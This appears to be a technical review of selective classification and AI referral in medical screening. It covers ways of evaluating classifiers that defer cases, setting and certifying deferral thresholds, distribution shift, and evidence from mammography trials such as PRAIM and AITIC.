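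Of the 185 patients with retinopathy of any severity, DAIRET flagged 110, a sensitivity of 59.5%. It cleared the other 75, all of whom had mild disease. If the hospital had checked only the flagged patients, it would have known of only those 110 cases, and sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%.

The ophthalmologist's grades are also an imperfect reference. One person graded the same photographs that the program read, so both would miss any disease the photographs did not show. Because the study left out people already diagnosed, none of its patients had severe retinopathy, and it cannot show how well DAIRET detects the most dangerous cases.

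### Estimating the answers a classifier withheld

Sometimes an evaluator knows the true class of every case but not what the classifier would have predicted for the ones it deferred. Choe and colleagues describe a hospital choosing between two commercial services that read scans but withhold some predictions. The hospital's radiologists may also be unsure about those scans, so the hospital may sometimes have to rely on the withheld predictions, but the vendors don't disclose them.

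Choe and colleagues propose comparing classifiers that defer cases by their counterfactual score, the average score each would get if it answered every case. The classifier in the running example has a counterfactual accuracy of 94.7%. In their own example, two classifiers are always right on the easy half of the cases and defer 80% of the hard half. On the hard half, the first would be right 80% of the time and the second 60%. Their accuracies on accepted cases are 97% and 93%, but their counterfactual accuracies are 90% and 80%.

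*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* proposed a score that also rewards a classifier for withholding wrong answers. The second classifier scores higher on this measure, 0.72 to 0.66, because more of the answers it withheld were wrong. This measure is more useful for judging whether a classifier deferred the right cases, while the counterfactual score is more useful to a hospital that may need the withheld answers.

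To estimate the counterfactual score, the evaluator fits two models to the test data. One predicts how well the classifier would score on a given input, based on the cases it answered. The other estimates the chance that it answers such an input at all. The estimate for each case is then

predicted score + (actual score − predicted score) / chance of answering,

with the second term left out if the classifier deferred. Averaging over all cases gives the counterfactual score. The division gives extra weight to answers on the kinds of input that the classifier usually defers, since these have to stand in for the withheld ones. The method is called doubly robust because its bias depends on the errors of the two models multiplied together, so moderate errors in both can still leave a small bias.

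In a simulation with 2,000 cases per run, the method's 95% intervals for the difference between two classifiers missed the true value 5% of the time, the intended rate, when both models were flexible. They missed it every time with simple linear models.

The method needs two assumptions. First, once the input is known, whether the classifier defers must be independent of whether its answer would have been right. This holds if the classifier has never seen the test cases and the evaluator has all the information the classifier used. The assumption can fail if the vendor trained the classifier on the same public data that the evaluator uses for testing.

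Second, the classifier must have some chance of answering every kind of input. An ordinary referral threshold violates this assumption because the classifier never answers cases in the deferred band. In the running example, the classifier is right on 98% of accepted cases but would be right on 65% of deferred ones. Any estimate for the deferred band has to extrapolate from the accepted cases, which contain no evidence of this drop.

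Choe and colleagues tested their method on a fixed threshold anyway. They gave the same image classifier two different thresholds, so the true difference in counterfactual score was zero, and the interval correctly included zero. They attribute this partly to the two versions having similar scores on the images they deferred, which a user could not count on.

They propose that regulators make vendors reveal the withheld answer on a small random share of deferrals. If the vendor in the running example revealed 5%, the evaluator would see about 50 answers, about 4 of them on positives. That might allow a rough estimate of accuracy but not of sensitivity, so a vendor whose classifier is meant to detect something rare would have to reveal a much larger share.

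### Estimating the effect of deferral

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much deferral itself changes the results. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the classifier decides it and one if a person does. The effect of deferring the case is the difference between the two.

If the evaluator has the classifier's forced answers on deferred cases, the average effect of deferral on accuracy in those cases is the reviewer's accuracy minus the classifier's, and the same calculation works for sensitivity. In the running example, the reviewer finds 72 of the 80 deferred positives and the classifier would have found 46, so deferral raises sensitivity on these cases by 32.5 points. It raises system sensitivity by 13 points, from 80% to 93%, because the system defers only 40% of positives.

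Palomba and colleagues calculated such effects for several data sets. In hate speech detection at 90% coverage, people were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on the deferred messages. Because only 10% of messages were deferred, this raises accuracy over all messages by only about 3 points, which can make a useful deferral rule look unimportant. For galaxy photographs, deferral reduced accuracy when coverage was below 70%, because people were less accurate than the model on the deferred photographs.

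Palomba and colleagues also split the results for chest X-rays by sex. At 80% coverage, deferral improved accuracy on men's deferred X-rays by 26.2 points, while the gains for women were smaller and not statistically significant. Their conclusion that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones is too strong. There were only about 180 deferred images across both sexes, so deferral may still benefit women even though the measured gains were not significant.

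If the forced answers are unavailable, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which economists often use to study rules with a cut-off. It compares cases just on either side of the deferral threshold. These should be almost equally difficult, so a sudden change in accuracy at the threshold is probably due to the switch from classifier to person. The design makes use of the fixed threshold that rules out the method of Choe and colleagues. But it estimates the effect only at the threshold, and cases in the middle of the deferred band may be quite different. Data from periods with different thresholds could extend the range, under further assumptions.

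Palomba and colleagues object that random deferral, which Choe and colleagues' method requires, would be impractical or unethical when people's cases are at stake. This objection is strong if the classifier's answer takes effect, but much weaker against the proposal to reveal some withheld answers, because a vendor can show an evaluator the classifier's answer while the reviewer still decides the case.

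The regression method assumes that the accuracy of both the classifier and the reviewer would change smoothly across the threshold. Palomba and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail if reviewers try harder on cases they know a model has deferred. Evaluators can't prove the assumption, but they can check for signs that it is false, such as scores bunched at the threshold or apparent effects at fake thresholds where nothing changes. The galaxy data failed both checks. On the other real data sets, most estimated effects were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because few test cases lay close to the threshold.

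Both methods also need confirmed labels for the cases they use, and in practice the accepted negatives don't have them. Counting these unchecked cases as correct would make the classifier's measured accuracy 100% just below the lower cut-off, so deferral would appear to do nothing or even reduce accuracy. An audit focused on cases near that cut-off would supply the missing labels there.

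## Setting the threshold and bounding the error rate

A designer can set a referral threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, from a limit on errors, or from the number of cases reviewers can handle. With any of these methods, the error rate on the test sample will differ somewhat from the rate on future cases. Statistical bounds show how large that difference is likely to be at most.

### Cut-offs from costs

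Suppose the classifier gives a case a calibrated probability *p* of being positive. Let C_FN be the cost of a missed positive, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_D the cost of a review, and let correct answers cost nothing. The expected cost of each possible action is:

- calling the case negative: *p* × C_FN
- calling it positive: (1 − *p*) × C_FP
- deferring it: C_D

Chow's rule chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If either kind of error has a loss of 1 and deferral has a loss of C_D, the rule defers a case when the classifier's probability of being wrong exceeds C_D, so the referral threshold τ on the classifier's confidence is 1 − C_D. A threshold of 0.9 therefore implies that one error is as bad as ten reviews.

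If the errors have different costs, deferring is cheaper than answering "negative" when *p* is above C_D/C_FN, and cheaper than answering "positive" when *p* is below 1 − C_D/C_FP. The rule is to defer when

C_D/C_FN < *p* < 1 − C_D/C_FP.

Suppose a missed positive costs 100, a false alarm 5 and a review 1. The classifier should defer cases whose probability of being positive is between 0.01 and 0.80. A single confidence threshold of 0.9 would wrongly accept a case with a probability of 0.04, where answering "negative" has an expected cost of 4, and wrongly defer one with a probability of 0.85, where answering "positive" has an expected cost of 0.75.

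Without a reviewer, as Schneider and colleagues explain, the rule with the lowest expected cost is to call a case positive if *p* is above C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), which is 0.048 here. Expected cost under this rule is highest at the cut-off, where it is 4.76 whether the case is called positive or negative, so deferral would never be worthwhile if a review cost more than that.

At these costs, the total for the classifier in the running example would be 6,450 with no deferral (40 misses and 490 false alarms). Deferring 1,000 cases would reduce the total to 2,490 if the reviewer made no mistakes. If the reviewer missed 8 of the deferred positives, the total would rise by 800.

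The cut-offs should also take the reviewer's mistakes into account. If the reviewer misses a fraction *m* of positives and raises no false alarms, deferring a case costs C_D + *p* × *m* × C_FN. Deferral is then cheaper than answering "negative" only if

*p* > C_D / (C_FN × (1 − *m*)).

The upper limit changes too, to (C_FP − C_D) / (C_FP + *m* × C_FN).

| Positives the reviewer misses | Lower limit for deferral | Upper limit for deferral |
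|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.07 |

If the reviewer misses 10% of positives, the lower limit barely moves, but the upper limit falls steeply. For a case that is as likely to be positive as negative, an alarm has an expected cost of 2.5, whereas sending the case to the reviewer has an expected cost of 6, made up of 1 for the review and 5 for the risk of a miss. Because a miss is so costly, more of the probable positives should go straight to the follow-up test instead of to the reviewer. This assumes that the follow-up test settles the case and that the reviewer's miss rate is the same at every score.

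### Fixing the error rate or the coverage instead

People often find it hard to agree on how to weigh errors against reviews. Franc and colleagues point out that the two may have different units, such as harm to patients for errors and hours for reviews. A designer can avoid weighing them by fixing a maximum selective risk and accepting as many cases as possible within it, or by fixing a minimum coverage and minimizing the error rate.

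| What the designer fixes | What varies | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of errors and reviews | Error rate and length of the queue | Agreed costs and calibrated probabilities |
| Maximum selective risk | Length of the queue | Cases with confirmed labels |
| Minimum coverage | Error rate | Confidence scores only |

Fixed coverage is the easiest option to set up. Pugnana and colleagues describe the usual method, which sets the threshold at a percentile of the confidence scores on a separate set of cases. For 90% coverage, that is the 10th percentile. Fixed coverage suits a clinic whose reviewers can read a set number of cases a day, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on errors.

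Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule has the same form for all three problems: accept a case if its expected loss is below a cut-off, defer it if the loss is above, and, if necessary, choose at random when the two are equal. A designer who fixes an error rate therefore also sets the loss assigned to a review, perhaps without knowing it. The result holds for any loss function, so the designer can limit the average loss on accepted cases instead of the share that are wrong.

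A limit on the average error allows some accepted cases to be much riskier than average. In the bell-curve example with equally common classes, a threshold of 0.9 gives a selective risk of 3.7%, but the accepted cases closest to the deferred band have a 10% chance of being wrong.

### Why tuning and testing need separate cases

A threshold usually looks better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. Suppose a designer tries 20 rules on 200 accepted cases each, and every rule has a true error rate of 5%. Each rule has a 6% chance of showing an error rate of 2.5% or less by luck. If the results were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of the 20 did this, and the designer would probably choose that one. Thresholds on the same score share most of their accepted cases, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

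The remedy is to choose the threshold on a calibration set, made up of labeled cases not used to train the classifier, and to measure the final error rate on a third set. (Calibrating a threshold is different from calibrating probabilities.) *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) divides 60,000 small photographs into six sets. The first three are used to train the classifier, choose its best version and compute one of the confidence scores. The fourth supplies the candidate thresholds, the fifth is used to decide which of them are safe, and the sixth is for the final test.

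A calibration set can also support a guarantee about future cases, as long as the calculation allows for the number of thresholds tried.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

The best-known method is selection with guaranteed risk, from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, *m* labeled cases, a maximum selective risk and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then works as follows:

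1. Sort the labeled cases by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted cases, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
3. Compute an upper bound, *b*, on the true selective risk.
4. If *b* is below the maximum, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time, for log₂ *m* steps, rounded up.

The output is the last threshold and its bound. The user should check that bound, because it can exceed the maximum if the confidence score ranks cases badly.

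The bound is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors among *n* cases would be just improbable enough. It solves

P(*k* or fewer errors among *n* cases, if the true rate is *b*) = δ / (number of steps).

Dividing δ by the number of steps, which is 13 for 5,000 labeled cases, corrects for trying several thresholds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is no higher than the bound, provided the labeled cases and all future cases are independent draws from the same population.

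Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with δ set to 0.001, using about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. With a maximum error rate of 2%, the classifier accepted 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of the accepted images wrong. With a maximum of 1%, it accepted 78.6% and got 0.9% of those wrong. At five of the six maximums they tried, the error rate was higher on the test images than on the images used to choose the threshold, as one would expect, but it never exceeded the published bound.

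The published bounds seem too tight. With the error limit set at 1%, the classifier made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 accepted images. The paper reports a bound of 0.99%, but its own formula gives about 1.5% for those counts. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence would therefore have required deferring more images.

The proof also assumes each threshold was fixed in advance, although the algorithm uses the errors at one threshold to pick the next. Gogulapati avoids this by listing all the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels. Five confidence scores, 21 thresholds for each and three calibration set sizes make 315 combinations, so each gets 1/315 of the allowed 5% chance of failure.

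This correction makes small calibration sets much less useful. To certify an error rate of 5%, a single threshold fixed in advance needs at least 59 accepted cases with no errors, while a threshold chosen from 315 candidates needs at least 171. With 250 calibration images, no threshold could be certified at 5% for two of Gogulapati's five scores. One of the five is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the possible answers. With 1,000 calibration images, this score accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the classifier got 2.05% of those wrong. That rate is well below the 5% limit, which shows how cautious the bound is.

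Another option is to choose one threshold on a development set and use the calibration set only to certify it, which removes the need for a correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which addresses when to trust a computer-checked assessment of a mathematics answer, gives both kinds of guarantee. These guarantees cover the complete system as fixed before calibration, so replacing any part of it requires calibrating again.

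### What a bound on total errors leaves open

These guarantees limit the total number of errors, which may be a poor measure of missed positives. Geifman and El-Yaniv list controlling false negatives as an open problem.

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows the difference in the running example. It contains every error rate reasonably consistent with the observed number of errors. If the true error rate were at the lower end of a 95% interval, the chance of seeing at least that many errors would be 2.5%. If it were at the upper end, the chance of seeing that many or fewer would be 2.5%.

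| Rate among accepted cases | Observed | 95% exact interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All errors | 184 / 9,000 = 2.0% | 1.8% to 2.4% |
| Missed positives | 6 / 120 = 5% | 1.9% to 10.6% |

The overall error rate is precise because it is estimated from 9,000 cases, but the miss rate is estimated from only 120 positives, so the true miss rate could be twice the observed one. An upper bound of 2.4% on the overall error rate hardly limits the miss rate, because it still allows enough errors to miss all 120 positives.

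More data narrows the interval slowly. Four times as many cases at the same rates would give 24 misses among 480 accepted positives and an interval of about 3% to 7%. The hospital would need confirmed labels for 40,000 cases, unless it could collect extra positives from elsewhere that resemble its own.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that can limit missed positives directly. The user supplies *n* labeled calibration cases, a target α and a loss between 0 and some maximum *B*. The method has one adjustable setting, and making that setting more cautious must never increase the loss on any case. The method chooses the least cautious setting for which

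(sum of the *n* losses + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Adding *B* treats the next case as if it had the largest possible loss. The expected loss on the next case is guaranteed to be at most α if the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The guarantee does not require the classifier to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated.

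To limit wrongly cleared positives, a hospital can calibrate the lower cut-off on positives alone. The loss is 1 if the classifier clears a positive and 0 if it defers it or raises an alarm, so lowering the cut-off can only reduce the loss. With 200 positives, of which 6 are cleared, the formula gives 7/201, or 3.48%, so the cut-off in the running example meets a target of 3.5%. A target of 3% would allow only 5 cleared positives. With 30 positives, even a cut-off that clears none of them gives 1/31, or 3.2%, so the hospital could not certify a target of 3% with this method unless it deferred or flagged every case.

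The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. If many hospitals each set a cut-off this way from their own 200 positives, about 45% would clear more than 3.5% of positives, and about 12% would clear more than 5%. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in its own cut-off needs an exact bound instead, which is 5.8% for 6 misses among 200 positives at a cut-off fixed in advance.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%. Because the target applies to the average share of pixels missed, a system could meet it while outlining nine polyps perfectly and missing a tenth entirely.

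Selective risk can rise when the referral threshold does, so the method does not work for it without modification. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if a higher threshold can increase the loss, the true loss can exceed the target by almost any amount.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to this case. It assigns a loss of 1 to each accepted error, 0 to each accepted correct answer and α to each deferral, so the average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. Because this loss is not monotonic, the method estimates how much the result depends on any single calibration case and tightens the target by that amount.

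On ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the adjustment was only 0.6 percentage points, which raised accuracy from just under 90% to just over. Learn then Test, an older method that controls the chance of missing the target as well as average accuracy, deferred more images. The new guarantee again holds only on average, and it depends on estimating the adjustment by resampling, which Angelopoulos has not proved reliable. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that choosing from a fixed list of thresholds also works if the calibration set is large compared with the list.

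### Guarantees for each class and their cost in coverage

Ordinary conformal prediction can fail on a rare class because it uses one threshold for both classes. For each case, it lists every label it cannot rule out. The system answers if exactly one label remains and defers otherwise. The threshold is set so that the list includes the true label in, say, 90% of cases. When positives are rare, the method can reach 90% overall while ruling out the true label for many positives.

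This happened in the passport photograph study by Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova. With one threshold for both classes, the list included the true label for only 81% of violations on average, and for 37% of posterized photographs, whose smooth shading had turned into flat bands. Class-conditional conformal prediction sets one threshold from the positives and another from the negatives. With it, the averages for the 14 requirements ranged from 89% to 92%.

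Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova show that, for yes-or-no questions, using one conformal threshold is equivalent to Chow's rule, and using one per class is equivalent to a rule with two cut-offs. The conformal versions take their cut-offs from percentiles of the calibration scores instead of from costs or a target deferral rate. This gives them a guarantee but doesn't make them more accurate.

The guarantee limits the share of all positives that the classifier wrongly clears, but not the miss rate among accepted positives or the number of cases the classifier defers.

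With a weak classifier, that number can be very large. In the bell-curve example at 2% prevalence, a threshold of 0.9 gives 96% coverage but clears 44% of positives. Clearing only 3% of positives requires moving the lower cut-off so far that the classifier also defers 45% of negatives, and coverage falls to 54%.

A stricter guarantee also needs more calibration positives, at least 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova tried to guarantee all 14 requirements on a photograph at once, which required 139 violations of each. Even the most common violation usually had fewer examples (the median was 114), and the system flagged every photograph for a retake.

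A system can satisfy any limit on errors by deferring nearly everything, so a useful guarantee must include coverage. *LEC* (2025) finds the threshold that accepts the most cases within an average error limit, but notes that its guarantee is empty if the system accepts nothing. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets targets for both coverage and error, using one threshold to decide whether to accept a case and another to decide how many possible labels to list. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds the error rate, the acceptance rate and the system's usefulness together.

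### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. If the population changes while the threshold stays fixed, coverage and error can both change, as they did when Shakir and colleagues moved their skin-lesion classifier from clinic images to smartphone photographs.

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, define coverage and selective risk on the population after the shift instead of the original one. They compare confidence scores under two kinds of shift. In one, the inputs look different, as with a new camera. In the other, some cases belong to a class the classifier has never seen, so any answer it gives for them will be wrong. They leave the choice of threshold to later work.

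A change in prevalence can do harm that is hard to notice. The table shows how the running example would change if positives became twice as common but the classifier treated each class as before.

| | 2% prevalence | 4% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deferred cases | 1,000 | 1,061 |
| Selective risk | 2.04% | 2.09% |
| Accepted false negatives | 6 | 12 |
| Deferred positives | 80 | 160 |

The number of missed positives doubles, but the deferral rate and the selective risk hardly change. A hospital that tracked batches of 1,000 cases would normally see about 70 to 130 deferrals per batch, so an increase from 100 to 106 would go unnoticed.

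The deferral rate can also fall as the system gets worse. In the bell-curve example at 2% prevalence, suppose a new scanner lowers every measurement by half a standard deviation. The deferral rate drops from 4.3% to 1.6%, but the share of positives that the classifier wrongly clears rises from 44% to 64%.

Monitoring the deferral rate is still useful because it needs no labels and can quickly reveal a change like the new scanner. A fall in the rate deserves as much attention as a rise. To detect the change in prevalence, the hospital would need confirmed diagnoses, for instance from reviewed cases and an audit of accepted negatives.

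If only prevalence has changed, the cost rule is fairly simple to adjust. It needs probabilities that are correct for the new population, and when prevalence goes from 2% to 4%, the true odds that a case is positive are about twice what the old score implies. The lower cut-off of 0.01 should therefore move to about 0.005 on the old scale. A class-conditional guarantee needs no adjustment, since it depends only on the distribution of scores within each class. Neither approach works if the images themselves have changed.

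*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites revealed a shift in the data that required new thresholds. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* calls setting thresholds a critical task for screening programs and stresses that developers need training images from the machines those programs use.

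Labels may not be available at a new site. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives a way to estimate a model's error there from labels collected elsewhere, even if only some of the original cases had labels. The estimate assumes that cases with the same measurements are equally likely to be positive in both places. A new scanner could easily violate this assumption, because the same measurement would then mean something different.

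Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, make a similar assumption and try to guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage in the new population. Their method uses labeled cases from the old population to bound the error and unlabeled cases from the new one to bound coverage. If it cannot guarantee both, it certifies no threshold.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested their method on 1,024 simulated combinations of settings. It certified a threshold for 583 of them when given the exact change in the population, but for only 8 when it had to estimate the change from data. None of the certified thresholds broke the method's limits, whereas thresholds from three simpler methods without such a guarantee often did. On real data, where questions about news articles replaced the original reading-comprehension questions, the method certified no threshold, and the researchers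 estimate that none could have met both limits. Their results suggest that guarantees under a changed population are possible but, for now, rarely obtainable without detailed knowledge of the change.

Moving the threshold also fails if the change has put cases in the wrong order. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that raising the threshold can lower accuracy on the remaining cases unless the classifier is, on average, no more accurate on the cases removed at each step than on those that remain. In a test on film ratings split by date, Doku measured confidence by the number of past ratings. Raising the threshold lowered accuracy at three steps, as often as deferring cases at random did, because a large number of old ratings produced high confidence even where tastes had since changed. When confidence was based on the age of the data or the disagreement between several models,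 accuracy fell at only one or two steps.

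## Evidence from breast cancer screening

The largest studies of referral by AI come from breast cancer screening. In most European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and women with suspicious findings are recalled for more tests. Readers find cancer in only about 6 of every 1,000 women screened, so an AI that reliably cleared normal exams would save radiologists a great deal of reading.

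If the AI clears an exam that shows cancer, a study can find the mistake in two ways. If radiologists still read the exams the AI cleared, one may see the cancer on the same images. Otherwise, the cancer may be diagnosed later as an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines an interval cancer as a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one.

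Some interval cancers are invisible or absent at the time of screening, so not every one is a reading error. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, by Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), two radiologists classified the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers as true negative, minimal signs or false negative. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), estimates suggest that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram.

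### Simulations on past mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated referral on exams from the German screening program. Their algorithm, from the company Vara, scores each exam and refers those between two cut-offs to a radiologist. In the main configuration, 97% of cancers in the tuning data scored above the lower cut-off, so the AI would clear about 3% of these cancers without a radiologist reading the exams.

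On the first test set, a single radiologist had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 93.4%. The AI did worse on both measures when it decided every exam, at 84.2% and 89.5%. Combining the two did better than either alone, at 89.7% and 93.8%, and the AI correctly cleared 60.7% of exams. The table shows the effect of moving the lower cut-off while the upper one stays fixed.

| Cancers above the lower cut-off in the tuning data | Exams correctly cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
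|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 71.1% | 88.0% | 94.7% |
| 97% | 60.7% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| 98% | 50.5% | 90.6% | 93.3% |
| 99% | 42.1% | 90.8% | 92.8% |

When the AI clears fewer exams, screening finds more cancers but specificity falls, because radiologists recall some healthy women whom the AI would have cleared. The last step sends radiologists about another 8% of all exams and raises sensitivity by only 0.2 points.

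These sensitivities are shares of the cancers that the original pair of radiologists found. The data contained no interval cancers, so a cancer that both radiologists missed could not affect the AI's measured sensitivity. The AI is also compared with a single reader, because the pair's sensitivity is 100% by definition.

CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system that Google researchers and others introduced in 2023, produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading on UK screening data at the same false-negative rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Both this result and Leibig's are based on old readings, so they depend on the assumption that deferral does not change how radiologists read. Jabbour's experiment called that assumption into question. Leibig and colleagues also assume that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI, including the wrong ones.

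Other simulations show that misses can rise quickly as the AI clears more exams. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes one in which leaving the lowest-scoring 60% of exams unread would have missed none of the cancers found at screening. Leaving 70% unread would have missed 0.3% of them, and leaving 80% unread would have missed 2.6%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 exams in which triage would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of cancers. All these miss rates count only the cancers that screening had found.

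### Deciding only when certain

Most of these systems treat an extreme score as a confident one. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands measured uncertainty separately, because neural networks are often overconfident. Their AI produces a probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

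The researchers had 41,469 past exams and used half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The AI was certain about 38% of exams, which left 61.9% for radiologists. The simulated system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 with standard double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 against 23.9. (The original figures use the sign ‰, for "per thousand". Misreading it as a percent sign makes the rates ten times too high.)

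The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the others, so the uncertainty measure identified exams that the AI reads less well. Unlike many referral rules, it did not concentrate cancers among the uncertain exams, which had 8.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 9.8 per 1,000 certain exams. The AI therefore decided about 41% of the cancer cases alone, so its errors on certain exams matter a great deal. Its sensitivity on those exams was 85.4%, slightly below the 88.9% of double reading.

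Only one cancer found by screening would have been missed. It was an early cancer, still confined to the milk ducts, in a 52-year-old woman. The first of her two radiologists had also missed it. Unlike Leibig's data, the Dutch data included interval cancers, but only 34, with about 17 in the test half. These are too few to show whether the AI would have caught many of the cancers that radiologists had missed.

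### PRAIM: tagged as normal but still read

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out another limitation of simulations in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If only the AI flags an exam as suspicious, the woman was not recalled at the time, so it is unclear whether the AI was right. Their study, PRAIM, used a later version of Vara's system in actual screening at 12 German sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of 461,818 exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist judged an exam normal and the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again.

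Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI, so the exams read with it and without it were not equivalent. Before adjustment, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After adjustment for who read the exam and what the AI predicted, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, which is 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Much of the measured benefit therefore depends on the adjustment.

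Radiologists in PRAIM read the tagged exams too, and in them found 45 of the cancers that the AI would have missed. These were 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study. The AI also ran in the background on exams in the control group, whose readers could not see its tags.

| Exams tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
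| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

At the control group's rate, readers in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the tagged exams instead of 20. They may have looked less carefully at tagged exams, which had a median reading time of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for untagged ones. But the AI group recalled slightly more women with tagged exams, which careless reading would not be expected to produce. Radiologists may also have chosen the AI for easier exams, and with so few cancers, chance could explain much of the difference. Data on interval cancers would help settle the question, but the 2025 results cover only detection and recall.

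Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams in the AI group. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. If the tag led readers to miss cancers, this calculation understates how many the AI would miss, because it can subtract only the cancers that readers found.

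Vara has since obtained European certification for an AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that PRAIM, the main published evidence, tested a different arrangement. Vara stresses its monitoring system, which tracks equipment changes, daily performance signals, and each site's detection and recall rates. The system restores full reading by radiologists if these go outside set limits.

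However, detection rates are a poor way to notice this kind of error. The median PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women and would expect to find about 250 cancers, but chance alone can move that number by 12% in either direction. A single site therefore couldn't detect a loss of 1.6% of cancers, or even five times that, from its detection rate. The other signals might reveal a cause, such as a new scanner, but confirming that cancers were missed would require follow-up.

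### AITIC: low-risk exams left unread

In the Spanish AITIC trial, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*) applied two strategies to the exams of the same 31,301 women. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without AI. Under the AI strategy, software called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. This strategy treated exams scoring 1 to 7 as low-risk and classified them as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

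The AI strategy cleared 19,917 exams and cut the number of readings by 63.6%. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, or from 198 cancers to 228. Recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%. The trial allowed a relative increase of 5%, so the strategy failed the noninferiority test for recall. Allegretto wrongly reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed. The published percentages imply about 220 extra recalls for 30 extra cancers.

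The net gain of 30 includes losses as well as gains. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts used in the table below. The first and last rows are calculated by subtraction.

| Cancers found by | Number |
|---|---:|
| Both strategies | 174 |
| The AI strategy only | 54 |
| The standard strategy only, in exams the AI had cleared | 11 |
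| The standard strategy only, in exams that radiologists also read with AI support | 13 |

The 11 cancers are accepted false negatives and the 13 are reviewer misses. Ordinary use of the AI strategy would not have revealed either group, because no second pair of radiologists would have read the exams. The AI sent only 36% of all exams to radiologists, and these included the other 241 of the 252 known cancers.

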